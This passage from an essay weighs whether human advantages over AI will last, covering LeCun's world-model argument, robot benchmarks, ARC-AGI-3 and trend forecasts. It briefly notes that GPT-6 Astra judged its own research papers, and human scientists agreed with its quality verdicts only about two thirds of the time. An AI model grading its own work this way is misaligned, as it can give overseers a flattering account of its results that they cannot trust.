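Marcus's critics can point to the same result. GPT-6 Astra, a trained network, invented that notation on its own while playing, so the missing ability may not require a different kind of system. The two sides could test this by agreeing on a family of questions like the car wash one and writing new versions for every model release. If an ability is missing because of how companies build these models, each new generation should fail at about the same rate.

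Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, emphasised a different gap in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), where he argued that a machine needs a world model, a learned ability to predict what will happen next and what its own actions will change. It could then plan by predicting the results of several actions before choosing one. He expects machines to learn much of this by watching the world, as babies do, and thinks text is a poor substitute.

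Robots are his best evidence. According to Stanford HAI, robots succeed at 89.4% of the tasks in RLBench, a simulated test of handling objects, but at only 12% of real household tasks. A person who can barely do arithmetic can load a dishwasher. But a robot may also drop a plate because of poor grippers or too little practice, so household tasks don't test the world model alone.

GPT-6 Astra's performance in the ARC-AGI-3 games is evidence against the strongest version of LeCun's view. ARC-AGI-3 explicitly tests whether a system can turn what it observes into a model that predicts future states, and Astra did this in games it had not seen. LeCun could reply that a 64-by-64 grid in which nothing moves until the player acts is much easier to predict than a kitchen. That seems right, but it narrows his claim from all world models to models of the physical world, and it limits the human lead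 to tasks such as clearing a table.

### Whether human leads are temporary

A third group expects most human leads to disappear because earlier ones disappeared quickly. Stanford HAI writes that tests meant to be hard for years are saturated within months. On OSWorld, the best AI score rose from about 12% to 66.3%, within six points of the human score. Anthropic and METR have measured a rapid rise in the length of tasks that models can complete.

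ARC-AGI-3 gives the clearest reason to doubt the sixth premise. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. The release of GPT-6 Astra within months would have disproved any conclusion that such models could not learn an unfamiliar game.

These trends have their own selection effect. Progress is easiest to plot on checkable tasks, which are also the easiest to train on because a program can grade thousands of the model's answers a day. Fast progress on such tasks is weak evidence about work without an answer key. The Carnegie Mellon test is closer to that kind of work, and newer models did better there too. GPT-6 Astra produced 11 papers out of 15 with no integrity problems, compared with six for GPT-5.6 Sol, four for Claude Opus 5.5 and none for the other six systems. But GPT-6 Astra also judged the papers,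 and human scientists agreed with its verdicts on scientific quality only about two thirds of the time.

Forecasts based on trends can also get the direction right and the date wrong, as when Epoch AI expected AI to pass the human range on FrontierMath by the end of 2025. Sceptics who say that "AI lacks something essential" give no date. Both sides could make their claims easier to check by naming the task, the people and the deadline. Ai2's *AstaBench update* (2026) describes one way to track results, which is to rerun the same 2,400 research problems on newer models such as GPT-5.5. For PaperArena, a sceptic could predict that three PhD candidates with GPT-4o will still beat the best agent on the hard questions at the end of 2027, and someone who trusts the trend should predict the opposite.
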